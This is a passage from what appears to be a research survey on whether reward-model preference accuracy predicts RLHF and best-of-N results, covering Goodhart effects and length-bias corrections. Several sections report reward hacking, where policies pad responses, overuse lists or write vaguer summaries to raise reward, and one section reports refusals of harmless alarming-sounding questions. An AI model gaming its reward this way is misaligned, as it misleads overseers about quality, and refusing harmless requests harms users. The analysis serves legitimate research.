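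Ma and colleagues report narrow confidence intervals for the accuracy of each reward model, based on roughly 1,000 pairs per domain. These intervals do not measure how the correlation might change with a different set of reward models. One model has a large influence here. The smallest InternLM2 reward model was the least accurate, at about 54 per cent, but came second out of six in both uses. Leaving it out raises the correlations to 0.70 for best-of-16 and 0.90 for PPO.

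The PPO results also varied widely. On the judge's scale from 0 to 1, the starting policy averaged 0.14. Training with the 7-billion-parameter InternLM2 reward model raised this to 0.33, but training with the 20-billion-parameter version lowered it to 0.08. Training with an 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model produced a policy that scored 0.36 on lifestyle questions and 0.02 on questions about society. These runs had no penalty for drifting from the starting policy, which may have made such failures more likely.

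### Which measures predicted people's votes

The studies above measure outcomes with tests or other models, whereas Frick and colleagues used human votes. For Preference Proxy Evaluations, they generated 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and scored them with each of nine popular reward models. For each reward model and prompt, they paired the top-scoring response, as the chosen one, with a response of random rank, as the rejected one. They then trained a policy on each reward model's pairs by direct preference optimisation and put the nine policies on Chatbot Arena without revealing their names. Over six days they collected 12,190 votes, some of them on comparisons with three untrained models.

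The Arena score in the table below works like a chess rating. The best policy scored 38 points higher than the starting one, which means it would win about 55 per cent of comparisons between the two. Each score has a margin of error of about 10 points either way.

| Reward model used | Accuracy on human votes | Accuracy on checkable tasks | Arena score of the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 66.6% | 69% | 1216 |
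| Athene-RM-8B | 64.6% | 62% | 1209 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 62.1% | 60% | 1204 |
| OffsetBias | 59.1% | 64% | 1200 |
| ArmoRM | 60.6% | 61% | 1189 |
| None (starting policy) | – | – | 1178 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 62.4% | 61% | 1176 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 56.6% | 56% | 1173 |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 61.0% | 63% | 1173 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 59.3% | 61% | 1172 |

Four of the nine reward models produced no measurable improvement. OffsetBias did produce one, although its accuracy on human votes was slightly below the 59.8 per cent achieved by always picking the longer response.

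Accuracy on individual human votes was the best predictor of the Arena score, with a correlation of up to 0.77. Accuracy on tasks with checkable answers predicted it less well, and maths was the best predictor among those tasks. When Frick and colleagues adjusted the Arena scores for style, the correlations with accuracy on human votes fell slightly, while those for the checkable tasks did not change. Vote accuracy may therefore predict the Arena score partly because both groups of voters liked the same style.

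How well a reward model ranked the benchmark's 20 language models had almost no correlation with the final result. For example, the larger Skywork model's ranking was the closest of the nine to the human ranking, with a correlation of 0.95. But the model had the lowest accuracy on individual votes, and the policy trained with it ended up no better than the starting one. Training depends on choosing between responses to the same prompt, and a reward model can be poor at that even if it correctly ranks language models by their average quality.

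Scores on the first RewardBench correlated negatively with the Arena scores. This is weaker evidence against RewardBench than it seems, because Frick and colleagues chose reward models for their high scores on it. The models' RewardBench scores differed little, so chance or tuning for the benchmark could have determined their order.

Nine reward models are also too few for a precise estimate. The 95 per cent confidence interval for a correlation of 0.77 runs from about 0.2 to 0.95. The 0.77 is the highest correlation from more than 70 combinations of measure and type of prompt, so it is probably too high.

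### A reward that measures only length

If a policy improves after RLHF, the reward model may have contributed only a preference for longer answers. Singhal and colleagues tested this by running PPO with the reward models they had trained on WebGPT, Stack and RLCD. On WebGPT, the average response grew from 100 to 230 tokens and the average reward rose by 0.82. To separate the effect of length, they sorted responses into bands 20 tokens wide and compared rewards before and after training within each band. The average gain within bands was only 0.02, or about 2 per cent of the total gain. The share was 27 per cent on RLCD and 53 per cent on Stack, where responses had less room to grow because they were already near the length limit.

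The 2 per cent figure is less reliable than it looks because WebGPT responses grew so much that few length bands contained many responses from both before and after training. With a stronger penalty for drifting from the starting policy, responses grew only to 120 tokens, which makes the comparison fairer. In that case, 15 per cent of the gain in reward did not depend on length, so most of it still came from longer responses.

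The researchers then replaced the reward model with a formula:

reward = 1 − |length / target − 1|.

The reward is highest when the response has exactly the target length, regardless of what it says. The target was 156 tokens for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. The table shows how often a simulated panel of human judges preferred each trained policy to the starting policy, along with the accuracies reported earlier.

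| Dataset | Accuracy of the reward model | Accuracy of the longer-response rule | Wins after PPO with the reward model | Wins after PPO with the length formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 61.5% | 55.7% | 58% | 56% |
| Stack | 70% | 59.6% | 58% | 59% |
| RLCD | 80% | 63.1% | 63% | 64% |

With 500 test prompts, each win rate has a standard error of about 2 points, so the two kinds of reward did equally well on all three datasets. On RLCD the reward model was 17 points more accurate than the longer-response rule, yet the policy trained on it won no more often. The comparison is slightly inexact because the formula stops rewarding length beyond the target, while the rule always picks the longer response.

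Language models judged the responses, and they may themselves favour long answers. But length cannot fully explain the results. On WebGPT, the policy trained with the formula won 56 per cent of the time with responses averaging 118 tokens, while picking the longest of eight responses from the starting policy won only 48 per cent of the time with an average of 141 tokens.

Without the drift penalty, the formula's win rate fell to 53 per cent on WebGPT and 51 per cent on RLCD. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty discouraged repetitive filler and so made the policy write more descriptive answers to reach the target length. If so, some of the benefit usually credited to a reward model came from the starting policy and the penalty. These reward models date from 2023, and the result may not apply to newer ones that depend less on length.

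### Why the correlations differ

The next table compares the studies that report a correlation. It includes *R-Align* (2026), which studied reward models that write a rationale before giving a verdict.

| Study | Reward models | How they were used | Measure of the outcome | Correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malik and colleagues | 113, from poor to excellent | Best-of-16 | Seven tests | 0.87 |
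| Wen and colleagues | 10, with different label noise | Best-of-N | Another reward model | 0.75 |
| Wen and colleagues | The same 10 | PPO | Another reward model | 0.64 |
| Frick and colleagues | 9 popular models | Direct preference optimisation | Human votes | Up to 0.77, but negative for RewardBench |
| Ma and colleagues | 6 | Best-of-16 | Language model judge | 0.26 (ranks) |
| Ma and colleagues | The same 6 | PPO | Language model judge | 0.37 (ranks) |
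| *R-Align* | Models that write rationales | RLHF | Average of several tests | 0.22 to 0.38 |

The range of reward models has a large effect. Suppose accuracy and outcome have a correlation of r across a wide set of reward models, and a researcher studies a narrower set whose accuracies have only k times the original standard deviation. If the relationship is a straight line with equal scatter everywhere, the correlation in the narrower set is

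kr / √(1 − r² + k²r²).

If the correlation is 0.87, halving the spread of accuracies lowers it to 0.66, and cutting the spread to a quarter lowers it to 0.40, without any change in the reward models or the test. On one of the benchmarks in *R-Align*, all the accuracies lay between 73 and 76 per cent, so a correlation of 0.37 there is not surprising.

Malik and colleagues used 17 reward models for both best-of-16 and PPO, which makes it possible to separate the effects of range and method. These correlations are calculated from each model's published score.

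| Reward models included | Correlation with best-of-16 results | Correlation with PPO results |
|---|---|---|
| All 17 | 0.92 | 0.72 |
| All except the worst | 0.87 | 0.21 |
| All except the three worst | 0.66 | −0.72 |
| Only the nine in the first row of the earlier table | 0.72 | −0.25 |

A single very bad reward model accounts for most of the positive correlation between accuracy and PPO results. Without the three worst reward models, which no developer would choose, higher accuracy is associated with worse PPO results, because the mismatched reward models are the most accurate. Among the nine matched models, the correlation is close to meaningless because their PPO results differ by only 1.2 points. For best-of-16, the correlation remains fairly high in every row.

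Best-of-N is easier to predict because the policy stays the same, whereas during PPO the reward model must score new kinds of responses as training goes on. Wen and colleagues' results for separate types of prompt fit this explanation. Accuracy on maths pairs correlated at 0.61 with maths results for best-of-N, but at only 0.15 for PPO. Wen and colleagues suggest that different types of prompt influence each other during PPO, since one policy learns from all of them. Direct preference optimisation, as Frick and colleagues used it, is closer to best-of-N in that the reward model scores only responses sampled before training.

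How a study measures results also affects whether accuracy predicts them. An attractive style doesn't raise the score on a test with known answers, but it may sway human voters and language model judges. A reward model that favours long, confident answers could therefore look useful in a study that relies on judges or voters and useless in one that relies on such a test. Preference accuracy should predict results best when the preference labels and the final measure favour the same qualities. If both favour the same superficial cue, however, a high correlation between accuracy and results doesn't show that the responses improved.

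### Measures that might predict better

Collecting more than two responses per prompt helps a little. Wen and colleagues found that increasing the number from two to five raised the rank correlation between accuracy and outcome from 0.635 to 0.656 for best-of-N and from 0.642 to 0.671 for PPO. These gains are smaller than the reported uncertainty in the two-response figures. With the total number of responses fixed, more responses per prompt generally worked better than more prompts, although the advantage shrank as the test set grew. With the number of human comparisons fixed instead and annotators' mistakes simulated, extra responses still helped somewhat for best-of-N but gave no clear benefit for PPO. Expected calibration error was almost useless as a predictor, with correlations of 0.17 and 0.06.

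The quality of the responses in the test pairs mattered more than which language model wrote them. For best-of-N, accuracy predicted results best on pairs of a middling response and a poor one. For PPO, it predicted results best on pairs of a very good response and a middling one, probably because PPO pushes the policy towards responses that score highly. Using only responses from the policy itself raised the rank correlation between accuracy and results from 0.61 to 0.65 for PPO but lowered it from 0.75 to 0.64 for best-of-N.

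Frick and colleagues found that a reward model's accuracy in its weaker categories predicted the votes better than its average accuracy did. Using accuracy near the bottom of the model's range across categories, such as coding, maths and easy prompts, raised the correlation from 0.77 to 0.80. They suggest this is because a policy can exploit a weakness in any one area during training. This is plausible, but the improvement is tiny for a sample of only nine reward models.

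Two proposals from 2026 change what counts as a correct ranking. *R-Align* also checks whether the written rationale supports the verdict, so a reward model gets no credit for picking the right response for a bad reason. On HelpSteer3, a preference dataset, this score correlated at 0.95 with results after RLHF, compared with 0.37 for ordinary accuracy. The method works only for reward models that write a rationale.

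*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) keeps the numerical scores and weights each wrong ranking by how much harm it is expected to do in training. Across policies from the Llama, OLMo and Qwen families, the weighted versions usually predicted results after RLHF better than ordinary accuracy did, but their correlation with those results was sometimes weak.

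## Why a more accurate reward model can work worse

A reward model that ranks 98 per cent of random pairs correctly can pick worse responses than one that ranks 90 per cent correctly. Preference accuracy measures how often a reward model ranks a pair wrongly, but the harm from those mistakes depends on which responses they promote and on how hard the developer optimises for a high score.

### Rare errors

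Suppose 1 per cent of a policy's responses to a prompt are padded, and these are also its worst. A reward model ranks padded responses above all others but otherwise ranks every response correctly. If two responses are drawn at random, the probability that exactly one is padded is 2 × 0.01 × 0.99 = 1.98 per cent. The model gets only those pairs wrong, so its accuracy is about 98 per cent.

Best-of-N returns a padded response whenever at least one of the N samples is padded. The probability of this is 1 − 0.99^N, or 63 per cent with 100 samples. The table compares this reward model with one that is 90 per cent accurate and makes random errors that are normally distributed and independent of quality. Quality is also normally distributed, and the table gives it in standard deviations above the policy's average response.

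| Responses sampled | How often the 98% model picks a padded one | Average quality with the 98% model | Average quality with the 90% model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2% | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| 16 | 15% | 1.11 | 1.68 |
| 100 | 63% | −0.72 | 2.38 |

With 100 samples, picking a response at random would be better than using the more accurate model. Even with two samples, the more accurate model does slightly worse than the noisy one, although it makes only a fifth as many mistakes. The noisy model mostly confuses responses of similar quality, while each mistake by the more accurate model ranks one of the policy's worst responses above a better one.

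A test set of 2,000 random pairs would contain about 40 with exactly one padded response, and the model would get all 40 wrong. A developer who split the results by padding would notice the failure at once, but few would think to check a cue that appears in 2 per cent of pairs. The same thing could happen if the rare responses shared a factual error or a strange string of characters instead of padding.

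RLHF can amplify the same error. If the reward model gives padded responses a score of 1 and all others 0, the share of padded responses rises from 1 per cent to 60 per cent under the earlier formula for the ideal policy when the drift penalty β is 0.2, and to more than 99 per cent when β is 0.1.

In practice, training may stop well before the policy reaches that point. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* shows that a response influences each update in proportion to its current probability, so errors on improbable responses have little effect at first. It proves that if the reward model is wrong only about sufficiently improbable responses, the policy stays close to the one that the true reward would have produced. But the threshold for "sufficiently improbable" shrinks exponentially with the length of training, so the guarantee is weak for long runs. Best-of-N lacks this protection because it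 selects a padded response whenever one appears among the samples and the reward model scores it highest.

### Regressional Goodhart

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being good once people optimise for it. The mildest version, regressional Goodhart, requires only that the measure correlate imperfectly with the goal. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. The tallest candidates will probably be better than average, but not as good as their height suggests.

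Suppose a reward is quality plus independent noise. The response with the highest reward probably has high quality, but it probably also has lucky noise. If both are normally distributed with mean zero, the expected quality of a response with reward r is

r × (variance of quality) / (variance of quality + variance of noise),

as Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, show. With equal variances, half of any apparent gain is noise.

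In this case accuracy does determine the expected loss. Best-of-N gets a fraction ρ of the gain possible with a perfect reward model, where ρ is the correlation between reward and quality. We can calculate ρ from accuracy using the conversion given earlier. A reward model with 72 per cent accuracy gets 64 per cent of the possible gain, and one with 90 per cent accuracy gets 95 per cent. The more accurate model is better at every N. This loss would occur even without superficial cues.

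Some evidence suggests that best-of-N behaves like this. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) treated a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the truth and trained much smaller ones on between 600 and 300,000 of its comparisons. They then ran best-of-N with up to 8,192 responses per prompt. The highest true reward at any N grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, as it would if the task were to pick from normally distributed values using noisy comparisons. For the smallest reward model, a plain logarithm fitted almost as well.

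They also prove an upper limit on the gain, for normally distributed quality:

gain ≤ σ√(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM))).

Here σ is the standard deviation of quality, K is the permitted KL divergence from the starting policy, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, moving the policy further cannot raise this limit but can still do harm. More data raises the limit slowly. With p = 1, going from 3,000 to 300,000 comparisons raises it by about a quarter.

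The link between accuracy and loss depends on the shape of the noise. With heavy-tailed noise, extreme errors are much more common than under a normal distribution. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, consider selecting only responses whose reward exceeds a threshold t. If the error is independent of quality and has a sufficiently heavier tail,

E[quality | reward ≥ t] → E[quality] as t → ∞.

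The highest-scoring responses are then no better than average, because their scores come almost entirely from error. But if the error has a light enough tail and quality has no upper limit, expected quality grows without bound. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) finds a worse case, in which the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than quality does, and higher scores among the top responses go with lower quality. Accuracy on random pairs barely depends on these tails, so a developer can't use it to determine which case applies.

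Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in real reward models and found little sign of them. When the reward model Starling 7B scored 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model, the scores were approximately normal, which suggests that its errors also have light tails. But the reassuring result requires errors to be independent of quality, and Kwa and colleagues think the errors of real reward models probably are not.

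Superficial cues are one reason to doubt that the errors are independent. In the padding example, the errors do harm because they all raise the scores of the same bad responses. Heavy tails are not the problem there, since no error is extreme.

### Responses unlike the test pairs

RLHF can make a policy write responses that it would almost never have written before. In those responses, a cue that correlated with quality in the test pairs may no longer do so.

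In the earlier example with two measurements, a reward model that gave length a weight of 0.157 was 0.8 points more accurate than one that ignored it. Suppose a policy learns to pad its responses by three standard deviations of length without changing their quality. The more accurate model's reward rises by 0.47, about as much as it would for a one-standard-deviation improvement in quality. The other model doesn't reward padding, so it is the better one to train against.

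Gao and colleagues use the term "extremal Goodhart" for a reward model's failure outside its training range, and their example is also length. If longer answers are always better in the training data, a reward model may learn that longer is better without limit, even though extra length eventually stops helping.

They used a 6-billion-parameter reward model as the truth and optimised policies against smaller models trained on its labels. For best-of-N, the true reward followed

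true reward = d(α − βd), where d = √KL,

with α and β fitted to the data. It rises until d = α/(2β) and then falls. Normal noise alone would make it rise steadily, so Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to extremal Goodhart. They also suspected that two reward models with the same held-out loss would withstand optimisation equally well, whatever their size or amount of training data, and found weak evidence for this. But all their reward models had the same architecture and learned from the same source of labels, which may have made them fail in similar ways.

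In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues compared reward models that differed only in their random seeds. They pretrained five copies of the T5 language model from scratch and fine-tuned each copy five times, giving 25 reward models for each task and model size. The 25 were almost equally accurate on held-out pairs. The largest models, with 3 billion parameters, averaged 71.4 per cent accuracy on summaries of Reddit posts, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points.

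Reward models with similar accuracy often chose different responses. Two of the largest models with different pretraining seeds agreed on the better of two summaries 78 per cent of the time, but on the best of 16 only 40 per cent of the time. Eisenstein and colleagues attribute the disagreement in best-of-N to distribution shift, but their figures fit regressional Goodhart at least as well. When one model selected the summaries, the gain in score under models with different pretraining was about 76 per cent of the gain under the selecting model, whether there were 2 samples or 64. With normally distributed noise, 78 per cent agreement implies a correlation of 0.77 between two models, which predicts almost exactly that share.

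The results after RLHF are harder to explain as noise. The next table shows how a larger T5 reward model scored chat policies trained against single reward models of three sizes. A smaller β means a weaker drift penalty.

| | 220 million parameters | 770 million | 3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on held-out pairs | 66.7% | 68.5% | 69.2% |
| Score with β = 0.3 | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.76 |
| Score with β = 0.1 | 1.43 | 1.48 | 1.59 |
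| Score with β = 0.05 | 1.03 | 1.83 | 2.02 |
| Score with β = 0.025 | −0.35 | 1.51 | 2.32 |

The choice of reward model hardly mattered with a strong penalty. With the weakest penalty shown, the smallest reward model produced a bad policy and the largest produced the best one in the table, although the largest was only 2.5 points more accurate on held-out pairs. That small lead did not indicate how large the difference between the policies would be. The larger T5 model was trained on the same preference data, so it probably shared some of the errors. A separate language model used as a judge detected more reward hacking.

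Several changes in the policies' writing involved superficial cues. In the chat data, about 8 per cent of both preferred and rejected responses were lists. After RLHF, lists made up about 50 per cent of responses from policies trained with three of the five reward models that Eisenstein and colleagues tracked. Always choosing the list would have done no better than chance on the held-out pairs, so researchers could not have predicted this increase from that baseline or from overall accuracy. Summaries also grew much longer, although the preferred summaries in the data were only slightly longer than the rejected ones. When the reward measured factual consistency instead, summaries became shorter and contained fewer numbers, presumably because vague summaries contain fewer details that could be wrong.

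Averaging five reward models with different pretraining seeds helped somewhat. In best-of-64 on summaries, the chosen response beat one from the starting policy 90 per cent of the time, compared with 85 per cent for a single model. But a policy trained against the average also wrote lists about half the time. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) gives a mathematical reason for this. Averaging cancels independent errors, but a bias shared by all the models remains, and the policy learns to exploit it.

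### Reward variance

Accuracy also doesn't measure how far apart the scores are, which affects how quickly a policy learns. Suppose a reward model scores nonsense at −1 and every response the policy is likely to write between 0.90 and 0.92, in the correct order. It is perfectly accurate, but the rewards during training almost never differ enough for the policy to learn much from them.

In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) analyse this using reward variance, the variance of the scores over the responses that a policy writes to a prompt. Policy-gradient methods such as PPO adjust the policy's weights in the direction that raises expected reward. Low reward variance makes their objective nearly flat, so small changes to the policy hardly change its expected reward.

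Their Theorem 1 puts a lower limit on training time. Let V be the reward variance under the starting policy, averaged over the training prompts, and let t be the time needed to raise the expected reward on a prompt by a chosen amount γ. Then

t ≥ C × V^(−1/3),

where C depends on γ, the drift penalty, the maximum response length and how sensitive the policy is to its weights. If V falls by a factor of 1,000 and C stays the same, the minimum time becomes ten times as long. The limit applies to the true reward as well as to the reward model's own score.

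Theorem 2 compares two reward models. For any starting policy π₀, there are a perfectly accurate reward model r and a very inaccurate one r′ such that

- accuracy(r) = 1, but the time to raise the true reward by γ can be arbitrarily long;
- accuracy(r′) ≤ 2/|Y|, but the time is at most C′/π₀(y⁺).

Here |Y| is the number of possible responses, C′ depends on γ, and y⁺ is a response whose true reward exceeds the starting average by more than γ. The inaccurate model works because it scores y⁺ far above every other response, even though it ranks the others in reverse order. With 1,000 possible responses, its accuracy would be at most 0.2 per cent. A more general version of the theorem covers almost any two levels of accuracy.

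Both theorems assume exact gradients and infinitely small training steps. Theorem 2 also assumes a policy with a separate adjustable number for each response, so the policy can't generalize from one response to another. It proves only that such reward models exist, not that they are common. It also doesn't apply to best-of-N, for which Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal. Low variance would slow training whether or not the reward model relied on superficial cues. A strong preference for length could even raise the variance, making training fast but partly in the wrong direction.

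To test the theory, the experiments used the reward model ArmoRM as the ground truth and trained five reward models on its labels. These differed in what share of their training pairs came from the policy itself, the language model Pythia-2.8B, rather than from the public UltraFeedback data. A sixth reward model kept ArmoRM's ranking but compressed the differences between scores. All the scores were on a comparable scale.

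| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% of prompts with the policy's pairs | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| ArmoRM, compressed | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| ArmoRM itself | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

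The compressed model raised the true reward much more slowly than less accurate models did. Training on one of the learned reward models worked better than training on ArmoRM directly for the first couple of passes over the data. With longer training, the true reward levelled off sooner under the learned models and sometimes fell.

Across the six models other than ArmoRM, reward variance correlated at 0.83 with the increase in true reward after one pass. Accuracy correlated with that increase at −0.28 when measured on the policy's responses and −0.51 when measured on UltraFeedback responses. The compressed model strongly influences these figures because it was built to combine perfect accuracy with low variance. The five trained models rank in the same order by variance as by accuracy on the policy's own responses, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the two among those models.

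The last two columns matter more for choosing a test set. The reward model trained without any pairs from the policy was the most accurate of the five on UltraFeedback but the least accurate on the responses it would have to score. Razin and colleagues found that reward models with this combination of accuracies were poor at training the policy and tended to cause reward hacking.

High variance is not enough either. In a second experiment with four public reward models, RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance but was inaccurate. Policies trained on it gained the most in its own reward, but not in the true reward. The best reward model of the four depended on the starting policy. Malik and colleagues similarly describe benchmark accuracy as necessary but not sufficient for good RLHF.

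### Mistakes that help

*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* shows that some wrong scores can speed up learning. In one simulation, the best response has a true reward of 1, a mediocre one has 0.8 and all the others have −1. If the policy starts out much more likely to write the mediocre response than the best one, training on the true rewards initially pushes it to write the mediocre response almost every time, and progress then stalls. If the reward model wrongly gives the mediocre response −1, the policy moves straight to the best one. The theory covers a simple policy with a single prompt, and no superficial cue is involved.

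An experiment with the language model Qwen3-1.7B produced a similar effect. Each prompt set two constraints on the response, such as starting with a verb. When one constraint was much easier than the other, the model sometimes learned only the easier one if it earned half a point for each constraint it met, but could learn both if only fully correct responses were rewarded. In other cases, the model learned both constraints quickly with partial credit and failed to with the all-or-nothing reward.

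## Correcting for a cue and checking the correction

A developer who finds that a reward model favours longer responses can change the training pairs, change the model, or subtract a length penalty from its scores. Any of these may lower accuracy on held-out pairs, because favouring length helped the model match the preferences there. Accuracy can therefore fall slightly after a successful correction or stay stable after an unsuccessful one.

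### Changing the training pairs

Length balancing discards pairs until length no longer predicts the label. Singhal and colleagues grouped pairs by length difference, in bins of 10 tokens, and dropped pairs until the chosen response was longer by a given amount as often as it was shorter by that amount. If the chosen response was 20 tokens longer in 300 pairs and 20 tokens shorter in 200, they would drop 100 of the 300.

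They also tried random pairing, which adds pairs that label a prompt's own rejected response as better than a chosen response from a different prompt. The table shows held-out accuracy, with the correlation between reward and length in brackets.

| Training pairs | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.5% (0.72) | 70% (0.55) | 80% (0.67) |
| Balanced by length | 52.6% (−0.13) | 61.9% (−0.09) | 73.1% (0.62) |
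| With random pairing | 62.5% (0.35) | 72.6% (0.37) | 80% (0.43) |

Random pairing weakened the correlation on all three datasets without lowering accuracy. It doesn't target length, but it counteracts the tendency for preferred responses to be longer, because the preferred response in each new pair comes from the rejected responses, which tend to be shorter, and the other comes from the chosen ones. If there were as many new pairs as old ones, preferred responses would on average be no longer than the others.

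Balancing cost 7 to 9 points of accuracy, and lost credit for length seems to explain only part of that. Let R be the reward's correlation with whatever the labels record, ρ the correlation of length with the same thing, and c the correlation between reward and length. If all three are jointly normal, subtracting the length component from the reward leaves a correlation of

(R − cρ)/√(1 − c²).

The accuracies of the original reward model and the longer-response rule give R and ρ. By this formula, the WebGPT model should still have been about 60.5 per cent accurate without using length, and the Stack model about 67 per cent. The balanced models were less accurate than this, at 52.6 and 61.9 per cent, so they had probably also learned less about features other than length. Balancing also shrinks the training set, by at least 11 per cent on WebGPT and 19 per cent on Stack if the longer response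 is preferred in the training pairs as often as the longer-response rule's accuracy suggests.

The less accurate Stack model was better to train against. The policy trained on it with PPO beat the policy trained on the original reward model 57 per cent of the time, with answers that averaged 148 tokens instead of 257. The policy from random pairing won 58 per cent of the time on Stack, but its answers stayed long. On RLCD, each remedy produced a policy that won only 44 per cent of the time. The language models that judged these comparisons may favour longer answers, which could explain some of the losses but not the win for much shorter answers on Stack.

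Tie training adds pairs of equally good responses that differ only in a superficial cue, with random labels. Moya and colleagues proved, for a simplified model of preference training, that this reduces reliance on the cue without harming what the model learns about quality. The earlier example with two measurements shows how. Suppose the two responses in each added pair have the same measured quality, and their difference in length varies as much as in ordinary pairs. If there are k added pairs for every ordinary one, the equations for the weights become

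a(1 + s) + bρ = 1 and aρ + b(1 + k) = ρ.

With s = 1 and ρ = 0.3, the results are as follows.

| Added ties per ordinary pair | Weight on length | Accuracy on ordinary held-out pairs | Accuracy if length stops predicting quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.157 | 75.8% | 74.2% |
| 1 | 0.077 | 75.6% | 74.8% |
| 3 | 0.038 | 75.3% | 75.0% |

Adding one tie for each ordinary pair halves the weight on length and lowers accuracy on ordinary pairs by only 0.2 points. In practice, it is hard to write longer and shorter responses that are equally good. If a language model pads each answer clumsily and makes the longer version slightly worse, a random label teaches the reward model to ignore that difference in quality.

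Crome, a method by Srivastava and colleagues, adds two types of counterfactual examples. In one, a language model changes something that matters, such as removing the advice on reheating from response A about frozen rice, and the label favours the better version. In the other, the two responses differ mainly in style and the label is a tie. The pairs that differ in quality are needed because a reward model trained on too many ties could learn to give everything the same score. Crome is meant to work without a predefined list of superficial cues. Wang and colleagues point out that Srivastava's team did not test it on RM-Bench, so its effect on pairs where style opposes correctness is unclear.

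### Changing the model

Another approach gives the reward model two outputs, one for quality and one for length. In ODIN, a 2024 method by Chen and colleagues, training pushes everything that correlates with length into the length output. The developer then discards the length output and uses only the quality output to train a policy.

A reward that doesn't correlate with length is not the same as a reward that ignores length. In the two-measurement example, better responses really are longer on average, so a model that scores only measured quality still gives longer responses higher scores, with a correlation of 0.21. To bring that correlation to zero, the model has to penalise length:

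reward = quality measurement − 0.3 × length.

Its accuracy is then 72.9 per cent, about 2 points lower than that of a model that ignores length. Many studies aim for a correlation near zero, but a correction that achieves this may have gone too far.

*One Bias After Another* describes a correction that needs no retraining. It works on the reward model's final internal state h, the long list of numbers from which the last layer computes the score. The researchers averaged h over verbose correct answers and over concise correct answers to the same questions. The difference between the two averages, rescaled to length 1, is a direction p that stands for verbosity. They then replaced every state with

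h − (p · h)p,

which removes the part of h that points along p, and computed the score as usual.

On GSM8K, this closed much of the gap between short and long correct solutions, both in the older model that favoured length and in the newer ones that penalised it. The five reward models' average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell from 70.1 to 69.3 per cent. The researchers call this no worse than before, but their test allowed a loss of up to 5 points, enough to separate the first and fifth models on the leaderboard. Removing a direction for hedging left the average at 70.1 per cent.

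The correction also tended to improve results in use. When the corrected reward models chose among 64 solutions to each GSM8K problem, average accuracy rose from 62.1 to 62.8 per cent. On AlpacaEval, a chat benchmark, the length-adjusted win rate improved for four of the five models. But the AlpacaEval test needed a new direction computed from other AlpacaEval prompts, so it doesn't show that a direction found on maths problems works for chat.

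The amount of correction matters. In the test with "confidence: low", "medium" and "high" labels, completely removing the confidence directions raised the correlation between preferred confidence and correctness from 0.18 to 0.39 in the Qwen-based 8-billion-parameter Skywork model, but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 in the Llama-based one. Removing only half of each component kept the Llama-based model's correlation at 0.35. In that model, the directions probably represented real differences in certainty.

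The method also failed for sycophancy. The researchers could not reduce agreement with a user's wrong suggestions without losing some agreement with correct ones or causing other problems. They think a single direction can't separate agreement from the useful signals that go with it.

### Reweighting the training pairs

Wang and colleagues kept all 74,508 of their Skywork preference pairs but changed how much each one counted. Their method, called patterning, starts with an ordinary reward model, built on Gemma 2 9B. They sampled many slightly altered versions of its weights and recorded each version's loss on every training pair and on the Easy, Normal and Hard parts of RM-Bench. If the loss on a training pair tends to fall when the Hard loss falls, giving that pair more weight should improve Hard accuracy.

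They then solved for the weights that should raise the Easy loss and lower the Hard loss, and retrained the model. About 5 per cent of pairs received negative weights, so the researchers swapped the chosen and rejected responses in those pairs. The measurements alone took about 2,000 hours on B200 GPUs. The same weights also raised Hard accuracy by 16.0 points for Gemma 2 2B and 13.6 for Gemma 2 27B, but by only 2.8 for Llama 3.1 8B.

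For comparison, they tried weights based only on the difference in word count. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over five runs in the first three rows. The last row is a single run, whose own control scored 87.6, 70.0, 42.0 and 74.0.

| Training weights | Easy | Normal | Hard | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 87.6 | 70.6 | 42.4 | 77.4 |
| Patterning | 73.6 | 69.1 | 56.6 | 76.0 |
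| Patterning, with one group of pairs restored | 76.7 | 70.7 | 57.0 | 76.0 |
| Length only | 46.3 | 66.7 | 72.0 | 64.6 |

The length-only model gained 30 points on Hard but lost 41 on Easy and more than 9 on RewardBench 2. It now does better when the correct answer is the plainer one, so the correction reversed the bias. Someone who looked only at Hard accuracy would miss this and choose that model. Wang and colleagues matched the strength of the length-only weights to patterning's instead of tuning it, and weaker weights might have done better.

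RM-Bench's safety questions include harmless ones that sound alarming, such as how to kill an enemy in a video game, for which the correct response is an answer rather than a refusal. As a side effect, patterning reduced accuracy on these questions from 96.3 to 52.2 per cent when the answer was more elaborate than the refusal. Wang and colleagues traced much of this drop to 2,112 training pairs in which the rejected response was a refusal and the chosen one was at least twice as long. Patterning had given these pairs an average weight of 0.27 and reversed the labels of more than a quarter of them. Restoring their weights to 1 raised accuracy to 83.0 per cent without reducing the gain on Hard pairs. Preferring the longer response was correct for these pairs, because a useful answer is naturally longer than a refusal.

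### Reading a fall in accuracy

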